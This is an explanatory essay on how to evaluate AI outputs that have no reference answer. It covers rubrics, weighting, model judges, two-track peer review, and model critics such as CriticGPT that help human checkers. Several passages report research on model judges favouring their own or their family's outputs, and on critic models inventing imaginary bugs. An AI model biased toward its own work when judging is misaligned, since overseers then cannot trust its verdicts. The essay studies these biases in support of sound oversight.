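The criterion "Deals adequately with winter" is hard to judge because two people can look for different things on the same page. The department could replace it with a narrower one: "The report gives the buses' range at −10°C, cites a trial for that figure, and says which routes the buses could still run." The department should also decide what earns partial credit, and let judges answer "cannot tell" so they don't have to guess.

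How to rewrite a criterion depends on why there is no reference answer. Nobody can check the report's forecast of the 2035 electricity price yet, but a judge can check whether the report says how expensive electricity would have to become before diesel was cheaper. To test whether the report is clear, the department can ask five councillors to read it and each write down what it recommends and what that would cost.

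Narrow criteria also leave things out. A report could give the range at −10°C and still ignore the power the heaters use while a bus waits at a terminus. One open question is therefore worth adding: what is the most serious fault the other criteria miss?

### Four answer formats

The department must also decide what kind of answer it wants from its judges.

| Format | Question about the bus report | What the answer can show | What it cannot show |
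|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | How good is it, from 1 to 10? | The judge's overall impression | The reasons, or whether two judges mean the same by "7" |
| Choice between two | Which of these two reports is more useful? | Which one the judge prefers | Whether either is good enough |
| Weighted rubric | How well does it meet each criterion? | Where the listed strengths and faults are | Faults that nobody listed, or whether the weights are right |
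| Acceptance against a professional's work | Is it at least as good as a consultant's report? | Whether it reaches a practical standard | What to fix, or whether the consultant's report was good |

Single scores are quick to collect but hard to reconcile. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, must write a legal judgment worth up to 100 points. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested several models on the exam. None passed the written part, and the model judges' assessments often differed from the official committee's. If one judge gives 70 and another gives 40, the totals don't show whether they disagree about the law, the reasoning or the style.

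Asking judges to choose between two outputs avoids the problem of what a score of 7 means, but judges can still differ in what they value. Ghiasvand and colleagues asked four model judges which of two critiques of a photograph, one written by a person and one by an AI, would be more useful to the photographer. When the AI critiques came from InternVL3-8B, a small model, GPT-4o preferred them in 81% of pairs and Claude Opus 5 in 9% of the same pairs. Yet when the judges rated how similar two critiques were in substance, any two judges were within one point on 98% of pairs. The judges seem to have understood the critiques in much the same way but disagreed about what makes one useful. The researchers did not ask the photographers, so we don't know from this study which judge was closer to their view.

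In research for IBM's evaluation tool EvalAssist, practitioners preferred scoring single outputs in some domains and comparing pairs in others, according to the AI Alliance, which plans to include the tool in its safety evaluation initiative. EvalAssist also checks whether a model judge keeps favouring whichever output comes first. People can check for this by showing a judge some pairs again in the opposite order.

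A weighted rubric produces a separate answer for each criterion, which people can inspect. *Autorubric* (2026) describes software that lets users assign positive weights to things an output should do and negative weights to things it should avoid. The software scores each criterion in a separate request to the model judge. This reduces the *halo effect*, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. For example, a judge who admires the bus report's clear writing might otherwise score its battery estimate too generously.

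### Drafting a rubric together

A model can do much of the work of starting a rubric. The department could give it the original question and eight sample reports, some good and some poor, and ask for twenty criteria. The engineer and an official would then delete the irrelevant ones, merge the duplicates and add what is missing. Next, they and a model judge would separately apply the draft to the same reports and compare answers.

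Suppose one criterion is "considers alternatives". The model passes a report that mentions trolleybuses in one sentence, but the engineer fails it. They could reword the criterion as "compares the cost and range of at least one alternative" and mark all eight reports again. Rewording would not help if the model had missed a page, or if the engineer and the official disagreed about whether trolleybuses deserve consideration.

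*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) tested a similar process with a tool called EvalGen. GPT-4 proposed criteria, and users edited them. For each criterion, GPT-4 then wrote several possible checks, either as code or as instructions for a model judge. Users gave sample outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool kept the check that best matched those grades.

Nine practitioners tried the tool on a task in which a model picked out well-known names from tweets. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, but participants typically removed some and added one or two of their own.

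The participants also changed their minds as they graded, which the researchers named *criteria drift*. Although grading required criteria, people had to grade outputs to discover what their criteria were. After seeing new kinds of faults, five participants wanted to add criteria, which the tool allowed only in a new round. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided that most would be enough. Twice, one of these two gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

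The paper gave the phenomenon its name in AI evaluation, though it notes that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they see more students' work. It argues that the criteria would probably not settle with more time, because people were adapting them to the outputs in front of them. The study is weak evidence for that prediction, because its nine experienced developers had only up to 40 minutes each and only three of them began a second round of revisions.

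Some of this drift is learning, and some may be lowered standards. Adding a criterion after noticing a new fault is usually an improvement. Changing "all" to "most" because the model often fails could be a sensible correction, or it could excuse bad work. The department should record the reason for each change, mark the earlier reports again, and then test the new wording on reports nobody used to draft it.

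Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automated system, on 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. EvalGen's four checks, based on criteria that people chose, caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On a second task, with transcripts of medical calls, the two systems did equally well, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria, and two of them graded the outputs, so the criteria may have matched the grades better than an outsider's would.

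Later work takes different positions on whether to keep revising. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes a method in which experts edit a model's draft rubric once and model judges then apply it at scale. Giving people the same rubric made them agree with each other significantly more often. In another project, RubricsTree, a panel led by physicians keeps revising a list of yes-or-no criteria as medical understanding develops. Keeping a rubric fixed allows scores to be compared over time, but revising it can take account of new faults. The department could number its versions and re-mark a few old reports whenever it changes the wording. Higher agreement would not prove that a rubric is better, because judges using the same rubric can make the same errors.

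Rubrics may need changes after an organisation starts using them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes model judges that monitor an educational AI system. One judge flagged excessive praise whenever it counted three praise phrases close together. The developers replaced the count with a requirement that the problem be unambiguous and dominate the response. They also replaced the single judge with a panel, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much the new wording helped.

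### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose the department receives two bus reports and scores each from 0 to 10 on five criteria. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Criterion | Original weight | Revised weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources support the main figures | 30% | 25% | 9 | 6 |
| Winter evidence is sound | 25% | 25% | 9 | 6 |
| Compares realistic alternatives | 20% | 20% | 6 | 7 |
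| Explains the trade-off between clean air and fares | 15% | 20% | 4 | 9 |
| Councillors can understand it | 10% | 10% | 5 | 9 |
| **Weighted total, original** | | | **7.25** | **6.95** |
| **Weighted total, revised** | | | **7.00** | **7.10** |

To get each total, the department multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Under the original weights, report A's total is 0.30 × 9 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.20 × 6 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 7.25, and report A wins. Moving five percentage points of weight from sources to the trade-off makes report B the winner, even though the reports and the judges' scores are the same.

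An even smaller change, 3.75 points, produces a tie. Few people could defend weighting sources at 30% rather than 26%, so the department can conclude only that the ranking depends on the weights. It should set the weights before it sees the scores, then check whether other reasonable weights give the same winner. If they don't, it should ask the council which criterion matters more.

Weighted totals also let a strength in one area make up for a serious fault in another. If unreliable winter evidence could leave passengers stranded, the department may not want clear writing to compensate for it. It could require a score of at least 7 for winter evidence and so reject report B under either set of weights.

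### Rubrics and professional comparisons in practice

*HealthBench*, a test of AI answers to health questions, uses this kind of scoring on a large scale (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI built it with the help of 262 physicians, and it contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is its points, after any deductions, divided by the most it could have earned.

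The researchers compared the model judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians on criteria that several physicians had also marked. In five of seven subject areas, it agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the benchmark was released in May 2025, earned 60% of the available points on average. This score is not the share of its answers that were safe, because an answer can earn many points for helpful details and still omit an urgent warning. Even when a model's average is high, people still need to look at the criteria that an answer failed.

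A model judge may not apply the criteria it is given, even when they come from physicians. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations, kept the answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criteria. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% with answers from LLaMA. The paper argues that the verdict should always change, but this is too strict for some reversals, because an answer that never mentions seeing a doctor would fail both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". Still, the low figures are a good reason to test any model judge with a few reversed criteria before relying on it.

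In *GDPval*, another OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compare whole pieces of work instead. The tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations and include preparing a legal brief or an engineering design. For each task, experts from the same occupation compare an AI system's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and say which is better or whether they are equally good.

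At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%), but disagreement was common in both cases. A win shows only that an expert preferred the AI's version. If consultants and AI systems both usually ignore depot charging, an AI-written bus report could win despite the same omission.

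In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compared each result with the work a freelancer had been paid to produce, and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The success rate is easy to interpret, but it does not show whether a rejected building plan needed ten minutes' work or a new design. The evaluators' original agreement rate of 94.4% is weak evidence that they shared a standard, because two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement would be better evidence now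 that the best model succeeds far more often.

### METR's hard-to-score tasks

Some tasks have neither a detailed rubric nor a professional's version for comparison. In one such task from METR's November 2026 tests, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs against a "bar", or minimum standard. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Yet the staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Perhaps a design can be competent enough to pass without being one researchers would choose to run.

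A bar lets experts judge the whole design without listing every quality they want, but their idea of the bar may change, as the criteria did in EvalGen. The models have improved more than the labels suggest if METR's staff now expect more than they did last year, but may have improved less if the staff have become used to a certain kind of design. Mixing some of last year's designs into this year's batch, without dates, would help to show which has happened.

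In another of the November tasks, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Earlier in the autumn, METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Tests like this are easier to score, because researchers can compare a model's ratings with the stored ones. But a model may lose marks for noticing a flaw that the raters missed, as with SPOT's list of acknowledged errors.

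METR also reports some results in words. In June 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and observed that the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Such a comment would help the transport department more than a score of 4 out of 10, because the department would know what to look for in the next report. But it is harder to use for tracking progress, because nobody can plot it on a graph or tell whether another reviewer would have made the same observation.

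### The objection that rubrics reward what is easy to list

A rubric writer can easily include "mentions depot charging" but will find it much harder to anticipate that a report might rely on a winter trial of a smaller bus with a different heater. Critics of rubrics therefore worry that judges will give high marks to long outputs that look thorough and too little credit for spotting the one thing that matters. They worry more when developers use rubric scores to train models.

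The photography study gives some evidence for this. Human critics were selective. They mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques, and exposure or mood in about 11%. Under the main instructions, every model mentioned composition in more than 97% of its critiques, and the models covered most other aspects two to six times as often as people did. The software that counted these mentions missed more of them in human critiques than in the models', so the true gap is probably smaller.

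GPT-4o then scored critiques from 0 to 3 on each of seven aspects. The average was 0.86 for people and between 1.30 and 1.78 for the seven models in this test. A rubric like this gives almost no credit to a person who writes only "crop out the lamp post", even if that is the best possible advice. The study does not establish that the human critiques were better, because no one asked the photographers, but it does show that scoring each aspect separately favours critics who comment on all of them.

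Supporters of rubrics can reply that the fault lies in this one rubric and that better criteria would fix it. The department could give points for putting the most serious problem first and deduct points for padding. *Rubricon* (2026) describes an automated way to find such gaps. A model drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one that best separates strong answers from weak ones. A model then writes answers meant to satisfy that rubric, and a separate check tests them for defects. The system adds a criterion for each defect the rubric missed and removes criteria that weak or evasive answers can satisfy.

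This is a good way to find loopholes, but it depends on a model detecting the defects. If the strong and weak answers both rely on the trial of the smaller bus, and the checking model doesn't detect the problem, the rubric will still have no criterion for it.

People can also look for such gaps by making an overall judgment. Before seeing the rubric scores, the engineer could read both bus reports and say which one should go to the council and why. If the other report scores higher on the rubric, the engineer and the department can look for the reason. A confident style may have impressed the engineer, or the rubric may not cover the fault the engineer found. Until they know which, the department should not dismiss a specific, serious fault because of a higher total.

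## Having one party write the critique and the other decide what it is worth

Suppose the transport engineer finds that the bus report's winter figures come from a smaller bus with a different heater. Someone has to decide whether this fault is bad enough to send the report back. The engineer understands the fault best, but is also the least likely to notice if it is imaginary or unimportant.

Wang and colleagues add reasons from scientific peer review. A reviewer may be a rival of the authors, may have spent little time on the paper, or may give middling scores for fear of retaliation. These problems are hard to detect, because a low opinion of a paper's novelty looks much the same whether or not it is sincere. The researchers therefore propose that one party write down the strengths and faults and another decide how much they should count.

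Human critiques contain many mistakes. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of 3,900 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. They used AI models to find criticisms that a paper's authors had disputed, and then used the chair's summary to decide who was right. By this measure, about 37% of reviews contained a mistaken point, though the chair's summary is only a rough guide to the truth. Most disputes arose because a reviewer had misunderstood the paper or missed a detail. AI reviewers made more mistakes than people did, so a critique from either source needs checking.

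### Do model judges prefer their own work?

A model that judges its own work may rate it highly for the same reasons that it wrote it that way. Deutsch and colleagues tested their claim that a reference-free metric gives higher scores to output that resembles its own. They searched for the outputs that each metric scored highest, treated them as reference answers, and scored each system by how closely its output resembled them.

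The resulting scores closely matched the metrics' own, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 for two translation metrics and 0.88 for a summary metric, where 1 is a perfect match. A translation that is better than the one a metric scores highest can therefore lose points for differing from it. In two collections of news summaries, nearly all the AI systems scored higher than the human-written summaries. However, Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of one of these metrics found no evidence that the bias had led it to rank systems wrongly.

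Some modern model judges favour their own work even when they apply a rubric. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave twelve model judges pass-or-fail criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a particular test. They counted how often each judge passed an output on a criterion it had failed. They then divided each judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on outputs from unrelated models.

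On the coding tasks, this ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and below 2 for most of the other judges. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its mistakes were rare but heavily favoured its own work. On the simpler writing instructions, only two of the twelve judges clearly preferred their own work. On HealthBench, the medical test with physician-written rubrics, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of five models did. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, judged its own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

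Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest a more innocent explanation for much of judges' apparent preference for their own answers. A judge that cannot answer a question may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer to it, and will sometimes pick its own by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks that one just as often, it isn't favouring itself.

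The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this comparison added, and the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference. In one reading test, a small Qwen model chose its own wrong answers about 30% of the time but chose other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Some preference remained in about half the experiments. Since Pombal and colleagues also found a preference after controlling for difficulty, self-preference is probably real but smaller than the early studies suggested.

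Judges can also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of openly available models from 2024. A judge from each family assessed the same answers, and no judge saw its own text. Answers from the Gemma family received 54.3% of the available support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three judges. This difference of 8.4 percentage points was the largest among the four families, and the smallest was 3.4 points.

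The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, is misleading. It made the Qwen judge look strongly biased mainly because Qwen's answers were the best, and the Yi judge look unbiased because Yi's were the weakest. Part of the real preference may come from familiarity, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict. Accounting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%.

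Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found a similarly misleading pattern in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs. AI-assisted reviews seemed especially lenient toward AI-assisted papers, but once the researchers controlled for paper quality, those reviews were more lenient in general.

The transport department can reduce the risk that a judge favours its own kind of writing by choosing one from a different family than the model that wrote the bus report. If it suspects bias, it should give the same report to several judges and compare their marks. A high mark from one judge could mean that the report is good, that the judge is lenient or that the judge favours writing like its own.

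### Two tracks and a chair

Wang and colleagues base their proposal on four principles:

- Whoever writes a critique should not alone turn it into a score or recommendation.
- Someone independent should check a judgment that could affect the decision, and should do so before it has any effect.
- People should be able to challenge a judgment and have it clarified, narrowed, given less weight or withdrawn.
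- If a judgment influenced a decision and later proves to be poorly supported, the record should show both the judgment and its correction.

Ordinary peer review already uses several reviewers and lets authors reply. But a harsh review may shape how everyone else sees the paper before the authors can reply, so Wang and colleagues want the check to come first.

The person or model doing the check asks three questions about the existing judgment rather than writing another full review: whether evidence supports it, whether it interprets the work correctly, and whether the problem is serious enough to justify the influence the judgment would have. For the engineer's criticism, the checker would first open the winter trial to see which bus it used, then look for any place where the report adjusts the figures for a larger bus. If the report makes no adjustment, the checker would ask how many routes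 the error affects. An error affecting two routes out of forty may call for a correction rather than a rejection.

The design has two tracks, so that people and models judge each other's critiques. In track A, a model writes a critique without a score. People record where they agree, where they disagree and what the critique leaves out, and then give their own ratings. In track B, people write critiques, and a model infers the rating each one best supports and looks for problems in it.

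Neither track sees the other's work until both have finished. A chair, or an editor at a journal, then receives everything and decides without using a formula to average the ratings. If the tracks disagree, the chair compares their judgments using the three questions and goes back to the paper if necessary. If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, the chair can ask for clarification, give the disputed judgment less weight, or prevent it from deciding the outcome alone.

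### The trial on one paper

Wang and colleagues tried the whole process on a borderline submission that ICLR had rejected in 2025. They chose it because its four reviewers disagreed widely, scoring it 3, 6, 6 and 8. On ICLR's scale, 3 means reject, 6 means just above the acceptance threshold and 8 means accept.

For track A, ChatGPT 5.1 read the paper and wrote a long critique listing six strengths and nine weaknesses. The researchers recruited three AI researchers and a PhD student to rate the paper from this critique. They could also look at the paper. For track B, ChatGPT received the text of the four original reviews without their ratings. It inferred a rating from each review, then compared the review with the paper and flagged any faults from a list of seven, such as "overly harsh" or "superficial".

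| Critique written by | Rating given by | Original rating | Rating in the trial | Faults flagged in the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Four people | None | 5, 5, 5, 6 | Not part of this track |
| First ICLR reviewer | Model | 3 | 6 | Superficial, inaccurate, misguided |
| Second ICLR reviewer | Model | 6 | 8 | Superficial |
| Third ICLR reviewer | Model | 6 | 6 | Inaccurate, superficial |
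| Fourth ICLR reviewer | Model | 8 | 8 | Inaccurate (minor) |
| Model | Same model (extra test) | None | 8 | None |

The first reviewer's critique shows what track B can add. The reviewer had rejected the paper, but by the model's assessment the written comments supported a rating just above the threshold. The model also flagged the reviewer's false claim that the paper had "no discussion" of possible defences, an error a chair could confirm by opening the paper.

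The mismatch does not show that 3 was the wrong rating. The reviewer had also rated the paper's contribution as "poor" on the original form, and the model did not see that rating. The reviewer may have had a good reason for the 3 and failed to write it down, in which case the chair should ask for it instead of replacing the 3 with a 6. The two sets of ratings are also not fully comparable, because the original ratings date from after the authors' replies and the trial had no replies.

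The model's flags also need checking. It labeled the first reviewer "misguided" partly for complaining that the authors had tested only one AI model, though its own critique in track A had listed nearly the same weakness. The reason it gave was that the reviewer had treated the limitation as a major flaw, so the disagreement may have been about how much the limitation should count. A chair who saw only the word "misguided" might miss that distinction and dismiss a fair criticism.

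In the extra test, the model rated the paper 8 from its own critique, in which it found no faults. The four people who read the same critique rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible sign of self-preference. But the model also inferred an 8 from two of the human critiques, so it may tend to give high ratings. Its critique was also much longer than the human critiques, which could explain why it called only those superficial. A fairer test would compare how the model judges its own critique with how it judges equally detailed critiques from other models.

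In a short questionnaire, all four recruited raters said the task was easier than ordinary reviewing. Three thought it improved the quality of their output. The fourth, one of the two who had looked at the paper, thought it reduced the quality and was concerned that the model's critique might be biased. The chair found the work neither easier nor harder and saw no change in quality.

The chair recommended rejection, as ICLR had done. Nobody knows whether that was the right decision, so the matching outcome is weak evidence of the method's accuracy. The trial shows only that the process is workable. To find out whether it leads to better decisions, researchers would need many papers and some independent way to judge the outcomes.

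### How much work it saves

Wang and colleagues also compare how much human work each arrangement needs. If a full review takes F hours and checking an existing critique takes C hours, four ordinary reviews take 4F hours. In the two-track version, two people write full reviews that a model checks, and two others check one critique written by a model. This takes 2F + 2C hours and also produces four ratings. An all-human version, in which a second person checks each of four reviews, takes 4F + 4C hours.

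The table assumes that a full review takes six hours. The hours are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Formula | Hours if a check takes 2 | Hours if a check takes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary reviews | 4F | 24 | 24 |
| Two-track version | 2F + 2C | 16 | 22 |
| All-human checking | 4F + 4C | 32 | 44 |

The two-track version saves 2(F − C) hours, so it saves time whenever a check is quicker than a review. The formula leaves out the chair's time. The chair has more to read but may also find weak judgments more easily. If the chair needs three extra hours, the saving falls from eight hours to five when each check takes two hours, and a two-hour saving becomes a one-hour loss when each check takes five. The trial's questionnaire covered whether the task was easier, not how long it took, so it doesn't give a value for C.

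Some of the saving comes from having fewer people read the paper. Four ordinary reviews should involve four human readers, but the two-track version guarantees only two, and two of the trial's four raters did not consult the paper. A department that used this method for the bus report should require everyone who checks a critique to open at least the pages it discusses. That would raise C, but without this requirement, everyone in track A might overlook what the model missed.

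An organisation with little time can check the most influential judgments first. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with clear recommendations to accept or reject, claims the decision depends on, points someone has challenged, and strong contradictions between reviews.

### Trials at whole conferences

Conferences have tested parts of this arrangement on a much larger scale. The strongest evidence comes from *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025. People wrote the reviews, and an AI system commented on them privately. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to parts of the paper they might have missed and flagged unprofessional remarks. The system did not see the reviewers' scores and could not change a review. The chairs who recommended decisions did not see its comments.

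The researchers randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. The system, which used Claude Sonnet 3.5, posted comments on 18,946 reviews. Two copies of the model proposed comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or trivial ones and a fifth put them in a standard format. The comments then had to pass automated quality tests. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the model Llama. After the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

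Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Those 100 reviews came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. Across all reviews, reviewers adopted about 18% of suggestions.

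The feedback had no clear effect on verdicts. Average score changes did not differ significantly between the groups, and ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment shows that a model can help people write clearer critiques without noticeably changing the decisions. It did not measure whether the criticisms became more accurate or the decisions better. The system also rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because the researchers allowed it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the paper.

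A year later, the AAAI conference tried the opposite arrangement, in which a model wrote reviews and people judged them. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. As in track A, the AI review contained no score or recommendation, but here its readers also read human reviews, and the chairs saw everything together.

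In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones on a five-point scale for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues. Almost half of the reviewers and chairs who answered said the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

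These answers support having a model look for faults and people decide how serious they are. They also raise a doubt about track B, where the model judges whether a criticism deserves the influence it has. If models are poor at telling minor issues from serious ones, people should give more weight to a model's factual corrections than to its inferred ratings.

Another machine-learning conference, ICML (2026), gave AI critiques no role in decisions. It sent authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline, and reviewers and chairs never saw it. Authors still benefit from this feedback if the criticism is sound.

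NeurIPS (2026) plans a randomised experiment that should give better evidence about how to combine the roles. For each paper, a participating reviewer works alone, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. Chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method the reviewer used. The AAAI survey could not provide this comparison of review quality because every paper there received an AI review.

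### When every judge reads the same critique

Even without a score, a model's list of faults can affect what people look for and how serious the work's problems seem. This is a form of *anchoring*, in which the first information people receive pulls their later judgments towards it. In the AAAI survey, only 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation, while 55.6% said it had not. But people may not notice this influence, especially if they read the AI review before forming an opinion.

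The raters in Wang and colleagues' trial gave 5, 5, 5 and 6, a much narrower range than the original 3 to 8. The researchers suggest that the shared critique, which listed many strengths and weaknesses, may have drawn everyone towards the middle. The raters' written reasons fit this explanation. Three of the four mentioned the unfair comparison that came first in the model's list of weaknesses. One rater who had not consulted the paper marked it down partly because the critique "does not identify any novel key technologies", treating an omission in the critique as a fault in the paper.

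There is also a simpler explanation for at least part of the narrowing. Wang and colleagues had picked a paper on which the original reviewers disagreed much more than usual, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without a shared critique. To separate the two effects, they would have needed another group to rate the same paper without the critique.

Either way, four ratings based on one critique are weaker evidence than four separate readings, because all four raters may miss any error the critique leaves out, such as the Fahrenheit mistake. Adding more raters would not help unless some of them checked the temperatures themselves.

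Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in the length of the critique. A longer critique gives people more evidence to check but has more influence on what they think about, while a shorter one may omit something important. The department could avoid part of this trade-off by asking each judge to read the bus report's summary and winter section and write down the report's most serious fault before opening the model's critique. The judge could then change the answer, and the department would have a record of both answers.

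The department could also vary the order of the points in the critique. Four judges might receive a version that begins with winter range, and four a version that begins with depot charging. If each group names the first item as the main problem, the order is affecting their judgment. Another four judges could work without a critique. If they find a serious fault that the other eight missed, the department should add it to the critique and ask everyone to reconsider, even if the eight had all agreed.

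## Using model criticism and debate to help a human judge

A model's critique can save a judge a lot of searching, but it can also bias the judge towards the issues the model raises. The case for using critiques assumes that people can often confirm a fault they would not have found, in work they could not have produced.

Suppose the bus report includes a depot timetable that must meet 40 requirements, such as never assigning two buses to the same charger at once. Writing the timetable might take a planner weeks. If it breaks one requirement, a planner who checks ten at random has only a one in four chance of finding the fault. But if a model points out that two buses are assigned to charger 7 at 11 p.m., the planner can confirm this in a minute.

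In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when small checks like these justify accepting a claim. Their reviewer accepts a claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. Extra checks catch more false claims, but they also lead to more true claims being rejected, because people make mistakes. If the planner wrongly fails 2% of the requirements that the timetable meets, even a perfect timetable has only a 45% chance of passing all 40 checks (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). So it makes sense to repeat a failed check before acting on it.

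The same analysis shows that many small checks can be more reliable than one large one if splitting the work makes each check easy enough and a check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim. The timetable meets the second condition because its requirements can be listed and sampled, but the claim "the bus report is good" does not.

### Faults that nobody can point to

The premise is weakest when a fault is spread across the work. Suppose the report calculates winter range by multiplying six factors, including battery capacity, heating and passenger load, and is 5% too optimistic about each. An engineer who checked each factor separately might accept them all, even though the range would be 34% too high. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual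 steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Other faults depend on context that the critic lacks. For example, the plan to convert half the fleet now will fail if the electricity company cannot enlarge the depot's grid connection until 2031. A model that has seen only the report and its sources may have no way to know about the delay, but a depot manager might spot the problem immediately.

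Omissions are also harder to confirm than errors. The engineer can check a claim that page 12 gives the wrong battery size by opening page 12, but may have to search all thirty pages to confirm that the report leaves out heater use at the terminus. A single paragraph on heater use there would be enough to refute the claim of omission.

Finally, some criticisms are matters of taste. If a model calls the introduction patronising, the engineer can read it but cannot look up whether the model is right.

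### A model lists faults and a person checks them

In the simplest procedure, a model reads the question and the report and lists possible faults. For each one, it gives the passage, explains the problem and names the evidence that would show whether the fault is real. The engineer checks that evidence, marks the fault as real, mistaken or unresolved, and then decides how much the real ones matter. The engineer should also look for faults that are not on the list.

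*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test of this approach. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They could run it and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The researchers compared these contractors' critiques with those of ChatGPT and of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code.

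Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also reported many more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The two results are connected because a longer list is more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one.

In a third arrangement, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. The resulting critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, though not more complete than the model's, and included fewer false or trivial complaints than the model's. Contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they improved on the model mainly by filtering its comments.

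McAleese and colleagues do not know the best balance between catching bugs and inventing them. For the transport department, the balance depends partly on how long it takes to check each reported fault. Suppose a short critique lists 8 faults, of which 5 are real, and a long one lists 20, of which 7 are real. If each check takes ten minutes, checking the long critique takes two more hours and finds two more real faults. The extra time is worthwhile if one of those faults could strand passengers in winter, but not if both are spelling mistakes.

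The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating dropped that much in only 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have lowered some ratings.

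These results are from models that are now more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how many bugs a current critic would catch. The researchers also used short pieces of code and did not test bugs spread across many lines. The study supports the premise for faults that someone can point to, but it does not show whether critics help with faults like the six optimistic factors.

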